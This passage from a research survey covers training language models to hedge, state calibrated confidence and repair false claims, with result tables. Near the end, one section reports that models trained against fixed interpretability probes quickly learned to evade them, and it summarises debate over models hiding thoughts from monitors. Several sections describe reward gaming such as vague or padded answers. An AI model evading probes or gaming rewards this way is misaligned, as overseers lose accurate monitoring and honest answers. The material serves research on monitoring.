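Another experiment tested whether a model has to learn from its own mistakes. Llama3-8B was trained on examples built from Mistral's answers, which contain hedges about things Mistral got wrong. After the first stage, its FA on biographies was 46.8%, worse than with no training. After both stages it was 69.2%, compared with 71.4% using its own data. The losses on the other two datasets were also small (1.6 and 3.3 points). Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's own answers matter for the DPO stage. Using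 them did help, but Llama3-8B got most of the benefit from Mistral's answers, perhaps because small models fail on the same kinds of fact.

The gains also extended to ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions not used in training, where FA rose from 71.3% to 84.3% for Mistral and from 77.9% to 87.3% for Llama. Raising the cap on hedging in the examples from 20% to 80% lowered Mistral's FA on biographies after the first stage from 54.5% to 47.0%.

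A LoGU model either hedges a claim or states it, without saying how unsure it is.

### A number after every sentence

Training can also teach a model to state how confident it is. In *Linguistic Calibration of Longform Generations*, Neil Band and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance" in long answers. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that helped a reader give calibrated answers to related questions.

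Software can't easily read confidence from such phrases. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, instead train a model to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. Scaled to between 0 and 1, the score is the stated confidence c, and f is how accurate a fact-checking model finds the sentence, also from 0 to 1. Apart from some rescaling, the reward is:

reward = f × log c + (1 − f) × log(1 − c)

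The formula gives the highest average reward when the stated confidence matches the sentence's chance of being true. If that chance is 70%, the average reward is −0.61 for stating 0.7, −0.69 for 0.5 and −0.76 for 0.9. Confident errors get the lowest rewards. *Rewarding Doubt* uses the same kind of reward for short factual answers. The confidence reward is the same for a false sentence with a confidence of 0.1 as for a true one with 0.9, so it doesn't penalize errors in themselves. A small added bonus encourages accuracy.

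One version of LoVeC applies this reward through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. A second version uses DPO on pairs of answers with identical sentences, where one answer has scores from fact-checking and the other has random wrong scores.

Supervised fine-tuning on the correct scores worked less well, apparently because it treats the scores as unrelated words. For a true sentence about King's College, Cambridge, the fine-tuned model ranked 10 as the top score, but ranked 0 and 1 next. After GRPO, the order was 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 0.

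The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on a fixed set of biographies that it had not trained on. Spearman correlation measures how closely ranking the sentences by score matches ranking them by accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Calibration error | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LUQ (agreement across samples) | 0.295 | 0.638 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.560 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.042 | 0.647 |
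| LoVeC with DPO | 0.073 | 0.656 |

LoVeC is far better calibrated than LUQ but ranks sentences only slightly better. The calibration comparison is somewhat unfair, because LoVeC was trained on labelled sentences and LUQ was not. Platt scaling, described in the section on revision, might close much of that gap with little effort. LoVeC has a clearer advantage in speed. It processed 792 prompts with Gemma-2-9B about 20 times as fast as LUQ, because it generates the scores along with the answer. Averaging the two methods' scores raised the correlation by a further 0.05 or so, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks.

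For revision, LoVeC has the drawback that it scores whole sentences instead of single claims.

### Training calibration and accuracy separately

Liu and Wang score single claims. In their method, CURE, the model first reasons about the question and says how sure it is of each point. It then lists its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Training proceeds in three stages:

1. **Format.** The model learns the layout from about 3,000 example answers, with confidence scores that a larger model has corrected using the results of fact-checking. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the reasoning.
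2. **Calibration.** DPO compares two copies of an answer that contain the same claims. The better copy has higher confidence in the true claims and lower confidence in the false ones.
3. **Accuracy.** GRPO rewards true claims. The reward applies only to the words of the claims and not to the confidence scores, so this stage shouldn't undo the previous one.

The reward in the third stage charges a fixed price, ε, for every claim:

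reward = number of true claims − ε × number of claims

Liu and Wang deduct 0.6 from the reward for each claim, true or false, so stating a claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. Roke's ten claims, seven of them true, would receive a reward of 7 − 6, or 1. Without the three false claims, the reward would be 7 − 4.2, or 2.8. Dropping a true claim as well would reduce it to 2.4. With a deduction of 1, no claim can raise the reward, and models trained that way became too cautious.

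When someone uses the trained model, software redacts every claim to which the model assigned a confidence below 0.8, a threshold that can be adjusted. The model then turns the remaining claims into prose, with the score printed next to each one.

Liu and Wang separated calibration from accuracy because training both at once failed. With a combined reward, the model learned to write more true claims but also to be confident about everything, until about 95% of its confidence scores were above 0.9. They attribute this partly to GRPO. Two answers to the same prompt contain different claims, so the difference in their rewards depends mostly on which claims are true and depends little on how well calibrated the scores are. Using GRPO for calibration alone gave an AUROC of 0.602 on FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to cause hallucinations, compared with 0.648 for DPO.

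LoVeC shows that GRPO can work for this purpose. Its reward depends mainly on confidence and penalizes confident errors more harshly than the squared-error reward that Liu and Wang tried, which may explain the different results.

With Llama-3.1-8B, CURE raised accuracy on LongFact from 74.5% to 90.2% and AUROC from 0.591 to 0.669. On FactBench, its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 77.1% for an earlier method that rewarded accuracy, detail and relevance without training confidence. Biographies were the exception:

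| Training so far | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| Example answers | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| Format rewards | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| Calibration | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

Accuracy rose by 20 points, but the confidence scores got worse. Liu and Wang say the untrained model looked well calibrated because it was usually wrong on biographies and gave uniformly low scores. That could account for the calibration error, but uniform scores would not produce the best AUROC in the table. The untrained model's scores came from token probabilities, which took almost no extra computation to collect. CURE replaced them with written scores that began much worse and improved but remained slightly worse.

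CURE also raised the FactBench accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, from 53.2% to 80.4%. But on biographies, only 24.6% of its claims were correct after training. A model that knows little about most people can't write accurate biographies of them, however well it judges its own confidence.

CURE's higher accuracy could come simply from giving shorter answers. To check, Liu and Wang used FactRBench, which lists facts that a good answer should contain. Except at extreme settings, CURE offered a better trade-off between accuracy and coverage of those facts than the untrained model or the earlier method.

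### Rewarding answers without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO to train a model without asking for its confidence. The researchers collect up to ten web pages for each training prompt in advance. During training, software retrieves the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B checks whether they contradict any part of the answer. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Checking the answer as a whole makes training two to four times as fast as with a reward that checks each claim separately.

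A model could earn this reward by saying almost nothing. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 30 claims has a 21% chance of containing no errors, and one with 10 claims has a 60% chance. Chen, Asai and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

objective = reward − β × distance from original model

In one experiment, lowering β from 0.003 to 0.001 led the model to write short, uninformative answers.

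| Training of Qwen3-8B | Wrong claims, biographies | Wrong claims, WildHallu | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO on more accurate answers | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.0 |
| Reward for share of supported claims | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 |

An all-or-nothing reward and a reward based on the share of supported claims reduced errors by similar amounts on WildHallu. But the share-based reward made answers to general requests much worse on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge their quality. Models could raise the share of supported claims by adding true but irrelevant statements or by staying vague. The all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for padding an answer that still contains an error.

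The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6), so the model was dropping mostly false claims. It also didn't seem to lose knowledge. When it had to answer every short question from PopQA, its accuracy was 20.6%, about the same as before training (20.2%). When it could say "I don't know", it did so 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

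The reward can miss false claims about obscure subjects. If a model invents a textbook by Edith Roke and no web page mentions her books, nothing contradicts the claim and the answer can receive the full reward. The biography results suggest that this did little harm, since the test counted unsupported claims as wrong and the error rate still fell sharply, though nearly half the remaining claims were wrong.

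*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out that checking the claims in an answer does not identify what the answer should have included. It proposes rewarding the model for covering the points on a checklist written for each question.

### Matching the facts or the model's own belief

LoVeC and CURE train models to state confidence that matches the facts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) focus on faithful calibration, which is whether stated confidence matches the model's own belief. They estimate that belief from the agreement between sampled answers. They point out that a model can have the right average confidence and still misreport which statements it doubts.

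Their model writes a confidence score after each sentence. It also predicts what share of those scores will be close to the agreement between its samples. The accuracy of that prediction is:

self-knowledge = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If an answer's scores match the samples better than the group average, training multiplies that advantage by 1 plus the self-knowledge value. A model that predicted 90% and achieved 50% would have a multiplier of 1.84, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. This improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. A second language model then turns the scores into hedges, so an operator can change the hedging style without repeating the training.

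Chen, Da and colleagues reject the model's own belief as the target for confidence scores in systems that people rely on. They call a score that faithfully reports a model's confidence in a falsehood "an accomplice to the error". Liu, Caciularu and colleagues partly meet this objection by rewarding correct answers and confidence that matches the facts, as well as faithfulness. Faithfulness is also useful in practice, because a model that reports its doubts accurately could give the user much of the information in a set of samples without generating them.

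### What OpenAI's guidelines ask for

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. "Express uncertainty" is one of its defaults, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of an earlier version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. As a guideline, it has less authority than the user-level rule to avoid factual errors. OpenAI trains its models to follow these principles, but the *Model Spec* (2025) says the released models do not yet fully do so.

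## The case for combining revision with training

Developers can combine revision with training by running a revision pipeline once, over a few thousand prompts, and training the model on the edited answers. They can also keep a detector running after training and teach the model how to respond when the detector flags a claim. CURE, from the previous section, combines revision and training in a simple way, by redacting claims according to confidence scores that the model learned to give in training.

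### Training a model on its own hedged answers

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT) teaches a model to hedge by adding hedges to its own answers and training it on the result. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, build the training data in four steps:

1. The model answers a question ten times.
2. An NLI model compares each answer with the other nine. The answer's confidence is the share of them that don't contradict it.
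3. A lookup table turns the confidence into a hedge. The table draws on research into the probabilities people associate with words such as "likely".
4. Another language model works the hedge into the sentence. In a cheaper version, software adds a stock phrase at the end, such as "It is likely."

The model then trains on all ten hedged answers. For Edith Roke's birth year, the ten replies from the section on confidence scores would become these examples:

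| Answer | Copies | Others that agree | Confidence | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | 6 | 5 of 9 | 0.56 | It is likely that Roke was born in 1884 |
| 1887 | 3 | 2 of 9 | 0.22 | It is unlikely that Roke was born in 1887 |
| 1890 | 1 | 0 of 9 | 0.00 | It is impossible that Roke was born in 1890 |

Because the minority answers stay in the data, the trained model should still answer "1884" about 60% of the time. Eikema and colleagues want to change only how the model expresses its confidence, and they leave correctness to earlier training. LoGU hedges claims that a fact-check found false. FUT needs no fact-checking, but if all ten replies gave the same wrong year, the model would learn to present that year as certain.

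The experiments used 5,654 questions from PopQA and three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training each model took about 2.5 hours on one GPU. A trained model needs only one pass to write an answer and its hedge.

To measure the effect, GPT-5 judged how decisive each answer sounded, from 0 to 1, and whether fresh samples contradicted it. For an answer with one claim, the score is:

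faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

The final figure averages this score over groups of answers with similar confidence, giving each group equal weight. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, because its score in each group equals the group's confidence.

| Method | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Untrained, told to express uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
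| FUT, hedge at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| FUT, hedge within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The 13B model did almost as well on two sets of questions that it had not trained on (0.76 and 0.77). Its accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA and from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions. The loss looks larger when compared with the 24.9% and 48.0% scored by the untrained model when it was told to express uncertainty. But the test marks any reply that contains the right answer as correct, so it may favour longer replies. It would even accept a reply that denies the right answer, such as "It is impossible that Roke was born in 1884".

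Such replies are common. On PopQA, the 13B model labeled its own answer "impossible" 34% of the time and "almost impossible" another 20%. For the question of who directed *Two of Us*, one sampled output was that it was almost impossible that Roger Michell had. That wording matches the disagreement among the model's samples, but a reader would take it as a denial that Michell directed the film, when the model is only uncertain who did. "This is a guess" would express that uncertainty more clearly.

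Eikema and colleagues tested only short answers, nearly all of which contained a single claim. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues object that training on sentence templates makes the wording repetitive, which would matter more in a biography than in a short answer. Their own method, described in the previous section, adds the hedges after training. In a human evaluation, its text beat the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons on average, on qualities such as naturalness and variety.

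### Training a model to make claims vaguer

Training can also teach a model to make claims more abstract. Conformal Linguistic Calibration needs many samples for its nested answer sets. To avoid this sampling, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme used the method's output to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rewrite a claim in a single call.

The training set contains 2,042 examples from SimpleQA and 1,728 from Natural Questions. Each example has a claim, a confidence level expressed in words, and the vaguer version of the claim that the calibration step had matched to that level. The model is prompted to make the claim less specific until it "would guess", is "somewhat confident" or is "confident" that the claim is true. One version of the rewriter was trained on these examples with supervised fine-tuning alone. A second had supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, which trained it to prefer the right degree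 of vagueness over clearly different ones. A third used odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a small penalty for the worse rewrites during supervised fine-tuning.

The test was to rewrite single claims from biographies, a kind of text absent from the training data. Every trained rewriter increased the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, and so did untrained Llama with the same prompt. But untrained Llama didn't consistently follow the requested confidence level, while the trained rewriters stayed more specific at low levels and became more accurate at high ones.

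| Original claim | "Somewhat confident" | "Confident" |
|---|---|---|
| The United States was founded on July 4th, 1776 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district | unchanged | it is in a district of Maharashtra, India |
| Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994 | he was born in 1994 | his birthday is not a typical or common one |
| Tadashi Imai died in 1999 | he died between the 1960s and 2000 | the date of his death is uncertain or not known |
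| Carl Rackemann played 10 one-day internationals | he played between 0 and 143 | he played a positive number |

The rewrite about Kadegaon shows how abstraction should work, since the village is in Maharashtra but not in Kolhapur. The last column also contains claims that are nearly empty. The one about Imai, who died in 1991, is worse because it presents a gap in the model's information as a fact about the world. The statistical guarantee doesn't carry over to the trained rewriters, since it applied to the original pipeline's answers to the original kinds of question.

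*Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains a model on examples in which it reviews a fact and then decides whether to answer. These examples have to include false statements for the model to reject. The model could memorise them, so the training method guards against reinforcing them. Two checks that need no such training, including agreement across samples, reduced errors mainly by refusing to answer, and lost many correct answers as a result. The trained models made far fewer errors and lost only a few correct answers.

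### Training a model to repair claims that a probe flags

The methods so far use revision to produce training data. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, keep part of the pipeline running after training as well. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and they trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to repair its own false claims:

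1. A probe reads Gemma's hidden states and locates checkable claims in the text, such as names, dates and citations.
2. Another probe estimates the chance that each claim is false. The software flags claims that score 0.7 or more.
3. Gemma sees the flagged claim in a separate prompt. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a short passage to match.
4. During training, a probe scores the repair, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring repairs more likely. Corrections and retractions each have their own probe.

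The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with access to web search. Gemma answered about 21,000 prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and history, four times each. Gemini checked nearly five million claims in the answers and found 23% of them unsupported. Without further training, Gemma then tried to repair the more than one million unsupported claims, but maintained 39.5% of them. Only 14.7% of its attempted corrections fixed the claim, while 69.4% of its retractions were appropriate.

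Retracting is so much easier that a model could learn to retract everything. To prevent this, the reward for a retraction has a lower ceiling and a penalty, λ, that changes during training:

retraction reward = 0.65 × (probe score − λ)

new λ = old λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

A correction with a probe score of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.9. A retraction with the same score receives 0.59 when λ, an adjustable penalty on retractions, is 0, and 0.39 when λ is 0.3. If retractions make up 60% of the repairs, λ rises by 0.04, and it keeps rising until their share falls back towards 40%. The original Gemma screens the repairs, and vague or unreadable ones receive no reward or lose points.

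When someone uses the trained model, the software looks for the first flagged claim in the answer. Gemma writes 32 possible repairs, a majority vote decides between correcting and retracting, and the reward probes pick the best repair of the winning kind. The software inserts that repair after the false claim, and Gemma continues writing from there. Each repair can influence the rest of the answer, so this is not purely post-hoc revision. The false claim also stays in the text, followed by a phrase such as "actually, let me check that".

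In an answer about cardiac arrest, Gemma invented a crash at Exit 27 of a particular highway to illustrate severe blood loss. The repair dropped the crash and named internal bleeding and dehydration as typical causes of low blood volume. Another repair went too far. Gemma had invented a businessman called Sigmund Eisner as a party to *Eisner v. Macomber*, and when it retracted this, it also cast doubt on the case, a well-known US Supreme Court decision on tax.

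### Where the 58% reduction comes from

On prompts held out from training, untrained Gemma made about 17.5 false claims per answer. The full system reduced that by 58%:

| Source of the reduction | False claims before | False claims after | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma makes fewer errors after training | 17.5 | 15.8 | 10 |
| Repairs appear in the text as Gemma writes it | 15.8 | 9.6 | 35 |
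| Repairs resolve the claims they address | 9.6 | 7.4 | 13 |

In the 13-point figure, a false claim counts as resolved once Gemma has properly corrected or retracted it, and the true claims that Gemma wrongly changed are subtracted. Using the trained model without the probes would keep only the first 10 points.

The largest part comes from inserting repairs during writing, which supports Varshney and colleagues' argument for fixing errors early. The repairs may also make Gemma more careful in general, since the text now contains an example of it checking its facts. Tests of partial versions help to separate the effect of training from that of the probes:

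| Version | Fall in false claims |
|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma, repairs inserted | about 31% |
| Gemma fine-tuned on graded repairs, repairs inserted | 39% |
| Gemma after reinforcement learning, repairs kept out of the text | 31% |
| Gemma after reinforcement learning, one repair per claim, inserted | about 57% |
| Gemma after reinforcement learning, best of 32 repairs, inserted | 58% |

More than half of the full reduction was thus possible without training Gemma. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, inserting repairs into untrained Gemma's text prevented 24.9% of its false claims. Yet Gemma properly repaired only about 21% of the errors the probes caught. Even a poor repair seems to help by interrupting the text with an expression of doubt.

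Reinforcement learning greatly improved the repairs. Without the inserted text, it still achieved a 31% reduction, with 10 points from making fewer errors and 21 from repairing them successfully. Supervised fine-tuning on the graded repairs was much less effective, although Prasad and colleagues fully evaluated only one such model. Generating 32 repairs instead of one added little.

The trained model achieved this without saying less. Its answers averaged 63.4 claims without inserted repairs, compared with 63.6 before training. With repairs, they averaged 59.1. Gemini preferred the trained model's unrepaired answers in 50.9% of about 1,000 comparisons, nearly a tie. Scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed, and the largest drop was two points on MMLU.

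### Missed errors and false alarms

With repairs inserted, the probes caught 56% of all false claims (recall), and 85% of the claims they flagged were false (precision). Gemma corrected 22% of the caught errors, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. So of every 100 false claims in the text, the probes missed 44, and Gemma corrected or retracted about 32 and mishandled about 24.

Training made false alarms more harmful. Untrained Gemma maintained between 29% and 44% of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, but after training it maintained essentially none. Training rewards good corrections and retractions but never rewards leaving a claim alone, so the model learned not to use the prompt's option to maintain a claim. As a result, the system damages roughly one true claim per answer, out of about 59. Rewarding the model for maintaining true claims might fix this, but it could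 also teach the model to maintain false ones.

About 3% of answers went badly wrong. In one, Gemma wrote about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, then inserted a retraction saying it had never heard of the case. For the rest of the answer, it alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

### Cheap rewards and a single grader

Probes make this kind of training affordable. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini grade the repairs during the first 300 training steps would have cost at least $344,064 in web searches. Grading them with probes cost $3,818 in computing time, about 90 times less.

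That comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked the five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 repairs. At the same price per search, this would cost roughly $58,000 and reduce the saving on a single training run to a factor of five or six. Later runs with the same model could reuse the probes.

Asking Gemma to grade its own repairs from 1 to 10 worked badly, though it would avoid most of these drawbacks. When each method chose from the same 256 repairs by the untrained model, the probes' choices succeeded 34% of the time and Gemma's 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written grades made it hallucinate more. Gemma's hidden states apparently contain information about the quality of a repair that it can't express when asked.

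The evidence for all these results depends heavily on Gemini, which supplied the training labels and graded the final answers using the same prompts and search tools. If Gemini wrongly rejects a certain kind of true claim, the probes will learn to flag those claims, and removing them will raise the final grades. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report how often Gemini was wrong. Grades from people or an unrelated model would be stronger evidence.

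### Whether training spoils the probes

A model trained on a probe's score may learn to score well without improving its behaviour. Its developers would then lose a tool for spotting errors. In *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a forum thread about Goodfire's wider plans, critics call this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique". They fear that if developers penalise the bad thoughts they can detect, a model will learn to hide those thoughts. One commenter replied that some designs might be safe and even useful, giving the example of human compassion, which seems to involve a reward tied to internal beliefs about other people yet doesn't fade with age.

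Prasad and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma during training. The probes never read the hidden states of the model being trained, so that model could change its score only by writing different text. The reward did not use the two probes that detect false claims.

After training, the researchers also ran the reward probes on the trained model's hidden states. The probes chose repairs about equally well from these as from the original model's hidden states, with a success rate of about 55%. Goodfire concludes that the model's behaviour was far easier to change than its internal representations, but acknowledges that this might no longer hold with more training.

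Even with a frozen copy, the model could still discover wording that scores well when the repair is false. Gemini's grades suggest this didn't happen on a large scale, because the success rate for single repairs rose from 17% to 52% during training. But the probes were trained to imitate Gemini's grades, so a weakness shared by Gemini and the probes would not show up in this result.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested a riskier design, in which training directly adjusts the hidden states that the probes read. Models quickly learned to evade fixed probes. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, the models became less harmful and more honest, and new probes could still detect both properties afterwards.

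## Whether the scores find the wrong claims

Revision can fix only the claims that a confidence score picks out. Yang and colleagues, who trained models to hedge with LoGU, blame weak scores for the poor results of post-hoc revision in their own comparison. The choice between revision and training therefore depends first on how well the scores find false claims. If the scores are close to guesswork, a reviser mostly damages true claims, and it makes more sense to train the model. Some scores are barely better than chance, while the best ones flag more than half of the errors but also many true claims.

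### SpanUQ against the alternatives

Zhang and colleagues trained SpanUQ, a hidden-state probe, in 2026 to predict how far 20 sampled answers would contradict each claim. On answers by Qwen3-14B, it ranked claims with an AUROC of 0.939. SelfCheckGPT, which compares samples, reached 0.808. Verbalised confidence reached 0.593 and P(True) only 0.526, because the model labelled nearly every claim true.

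This test favours SpanUQ partly because SelfCheckGPT, verbalised confidence and P(True) each gave one score to the whole answer, which the researchers then copied to every claim in it. On Edith Roke's biography, each of these methods would give all ten claims the same score, so its AUROC within the biography would be 0.5, however well it distinguished good biographies from bad ones. SelfCheckGPT normally scores single sentences, so using one score for the whole answer put it at a disadvantage.

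The other problem is that SpanUQ was trained on the same kind of labels used to test it, which counted a claim as wrong if at least half of the samples that mentioned it contradicted it. The only baseline trained on such labels was a simpler probe, which Zhang and colleagues also gave the correct boundaries of each claim. That probe reached 0.881, so most of SpanUQ's lead over the untrained scores probably comes from training on the labels and scoring claims separately, and less from its elaborate design.

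A second test avoids the label problem. It uses the 2,000 claims that five people checked against outside sources, and they judged 18.6% of them wrong. Zhang and colleagues report how many errors remain after each score removes its most uncertain claims. The last two columns below follow from those figures:

| Score (Qwen3-14B) | AUROC against sample agreement | Wrong claims left after removing 20% | Share of all errors caught | Share of removed claims that were wrong |
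|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 0.939 | 10.5% | 55% | 51% |
| Simpler probe | 0.881 | 12.8% | 45% | 42% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.808 | 16.1% | 31% | 29% |
| Token entropy | 0.603 | 15.2% | 35% | 32% |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.593 | 16.4% | 29% | 27% |
| P(True) | 0.526 | 16.8% | 28% | 26% |
| Random removal | 0.5 | 18.6% | 20% | 19% |

Of the 2,000 claims, 372 were wrong. Removing the 400 that SpanUQ scored as most uncertain left 1,600, of which 10.5%, or 168, were wrong. The removed claims therefore included 204 errors, or 55% of the total, and 196 true claims. Perfect scoring would have caught all 372 errors and removed only 28 true claims.

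Removing more claims quickly becomes less effective. The next 400 contain about 73 errors, or 18%, which is no better than picking claims at random from the original answers. After 60% of the claims are removed, 6.3% of the rest are still wrong. Hedging or abstraction therefore seem better than redaction, since about half of the claims that even SpanUQ flags first are true, and a true claim is still useful to the reader when made vaguer.

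The human verdicts also change the order of the other scores. SelfCheckGPT did much better than token entropy when the labels measured agreement between samples, but worse when people judged whether the claims were true. Both scores had the same disadvantages in the two tests, so the labels probably explain the reversal. A high AUROC on labels based on sample agreement is therefore weak evidence that a score finds errors.

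### How much the probe loses

No method in the table samples several answers and checks every claim against each one, but Zhang and colleagues did this to make their labels, so the human verdicts show how well it works. Of the 2,000 claims, 438 had a label of 0.2 or more, and about 282 of those were wrong. Removing all 438 would catch 76% of the errors and leave 1,562 claims, of which 5.8% were wrong. SpanUQ leaves a higher error rate even after removing 60% of the claims.

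The sampling had advantages that an ordinary pipeline lacks. It used 20 samples, and Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than Qwen3-14B, compared them with the claims. If Claude's own knowledge influenced its verdicts, the labels would look more accurate than agreement with the samples alone could make them. Still, the gap is large, so SpanUQ is a faster but less accurate substitute for checking every claim against samples.

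The human test gives little evidence about ranking within a single answer, because its claims were a random sample from many answers. SpanUQ was also tested against its own labels, which are based on sample agreement. In pairs of claims from the same answer where one had high uncertainty and the other low, it ranked the more uncertain claim first 94% of the time. By the same labels, its AUROC was nearly as good for obscure people (0.937) as for famous ones (0.953).

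Performance was similar across the five models tested, with AUROCs from 0.908 to 0.944 in a single training run per model. The average over five runs was lower for every model. Mistral-7B had the largest drop, from 0.908 to 0.884.

These averages hide differences between individual cases. In a biography of the actor John Derek, SpanUQ scored the uncertainty of an invented birth name, birth date and parentage at 0.89 to 0.95, and that of facts about his career at 0.03. In an answer about the University of Alabama, it scored the claim that Kennedy sent federal troops at only 0.09, although 71% of the samples that took a position on the claim contradicted it.

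### Why stated confidence works in one study and fails in another

Goren and colleagues chose verbalised confidence for Selective Abstraction because it beat the alternatives in their own test, which used one model, gpt-oss-120b, to write the FActScore biographies. Verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.69 for the best of many scores based on token probabilities and 0.35 for P(True). Using these scores to guide abstraction gave areas under the risk-coverage curve of 44.3, 52.3 and 69.4 respectively, where lower is better.

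P(True)'s AUROC of 0.35 is worse than guessing, because it usually gave wrong claims higher scores than correct ones. Reversing its scores would have produced 0.65. It came last in both studies, which is a good reason to avoid it unless a test on the model in question shows otherwise. The results for verbalised confidence are harder to reconcile, since 0.74 would make it useful but 0.593 is barely better than guessing.

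The labels explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. Goren and colleagues labelled claims by searching Wikipedia, while Zhang and colleagues used agreement between samples. But verbalised confidence also did badly on the human-checked claims, where it caught 29% of the errors and random removal would have caught 20%.

The subjects differed too. Biographies of both famous and obscure people contain some claims that are very likely to be right and others that are very likely to be wrong, which makes them easy to rank. Only a tenth of Zhang and colleagues' prompts asked for biographies, and two thirds were search queries and trivia questions. The models also differ in size and training, and gpt-oss-120b reasons before it answers.

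The most important difference seems to be how the studies prompted the model. Goren and colleagues had the model reason about each claim before scoring it, while Zhang and colleagues used one number for the whole answer. One number can't show both high confidence that Roke was a chemist and low confidence about when she was born. No study has changed the prompt while keeping the model, subjects and labels fixed, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

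The token-probability scores in Goren and colleagues' comparison also had a disadvantage. The claims were worded differently from the original answer, so the researchers fed each finished claim back into the model and measured the probability of its words. This only approximates the model's uncertainty when it wrote the answer. On the other hand, they picked the best token-probability score after seeing the results, which makes that score look better than it should. They left out every method that needs several samples, so their result doesn't show that stated confidence beats agreement between samples.

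### Agreement scores on five models

Bouchard and colleagues made that comparison in 2026, with ten samples per prompt. They asked five models for biographies and for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the claims against Wikipedia. These are the AUROCs of the best claim-level score for each model:

| Model | Biographies | Science and geography |
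|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Checking each claim against the samples with an NLI model was the best method in three of the ten cases. Graph-based scores were best in the other seven, but by no more than 0.01. Verbalised confidence, this time requested for each claim, did worse than both but better than turning each claim into a question and comparing the replies. That last method rarely scored above 0.6.

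The questions failed because many claims have no natural question with a single right answer. One claim was that Katherine Ryan was an actor. A model asked for her profession can correctly reply "comedian", "writer" or "presenter", and the scoring method counts this variety as uncertainty. Asking whether she was an actor gives the answer away. Claims about dates and birthplaces don't have this problem, so the method may still be useful for them.

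AUROCs were lower outside biographies for all five models, and dropped most for Gemini 2.5 Flash (by 0.13) and Llama 4 Maverick (by 0.12). Most of the evidence on revision comes from biographies, so those results may be too optimistic for other subjects. The science and geography topics were the ones with the longest Wikipedia articles, and obscure topics could be even harder.

Scores with an AUROC of 0.80 can still be useful for filtering. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. These figures imply that the filter removed about 82% of the errors, but also that about 54% of the claims it removed were correct.

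Bakman and colleagues (2025) tested 19 scoring methods under realistic conditions and found that most were very sensitive to the choice of threshold when the calibration questions differed from the questions being scored. Combining several scores notably improved performance.

### A test with exact answers

All these results depend on a judge, human or automated, to decide which claims are true, and the judge's errors can change which score looks best. Amit and colleagues avoid the need for a judge with SALT, a benchmark of six tasks in which software generates both the problem and its one correct long answer, so it can check every item exactly. The software can also generate unlimited new problems, so a model cannot have memorised them.

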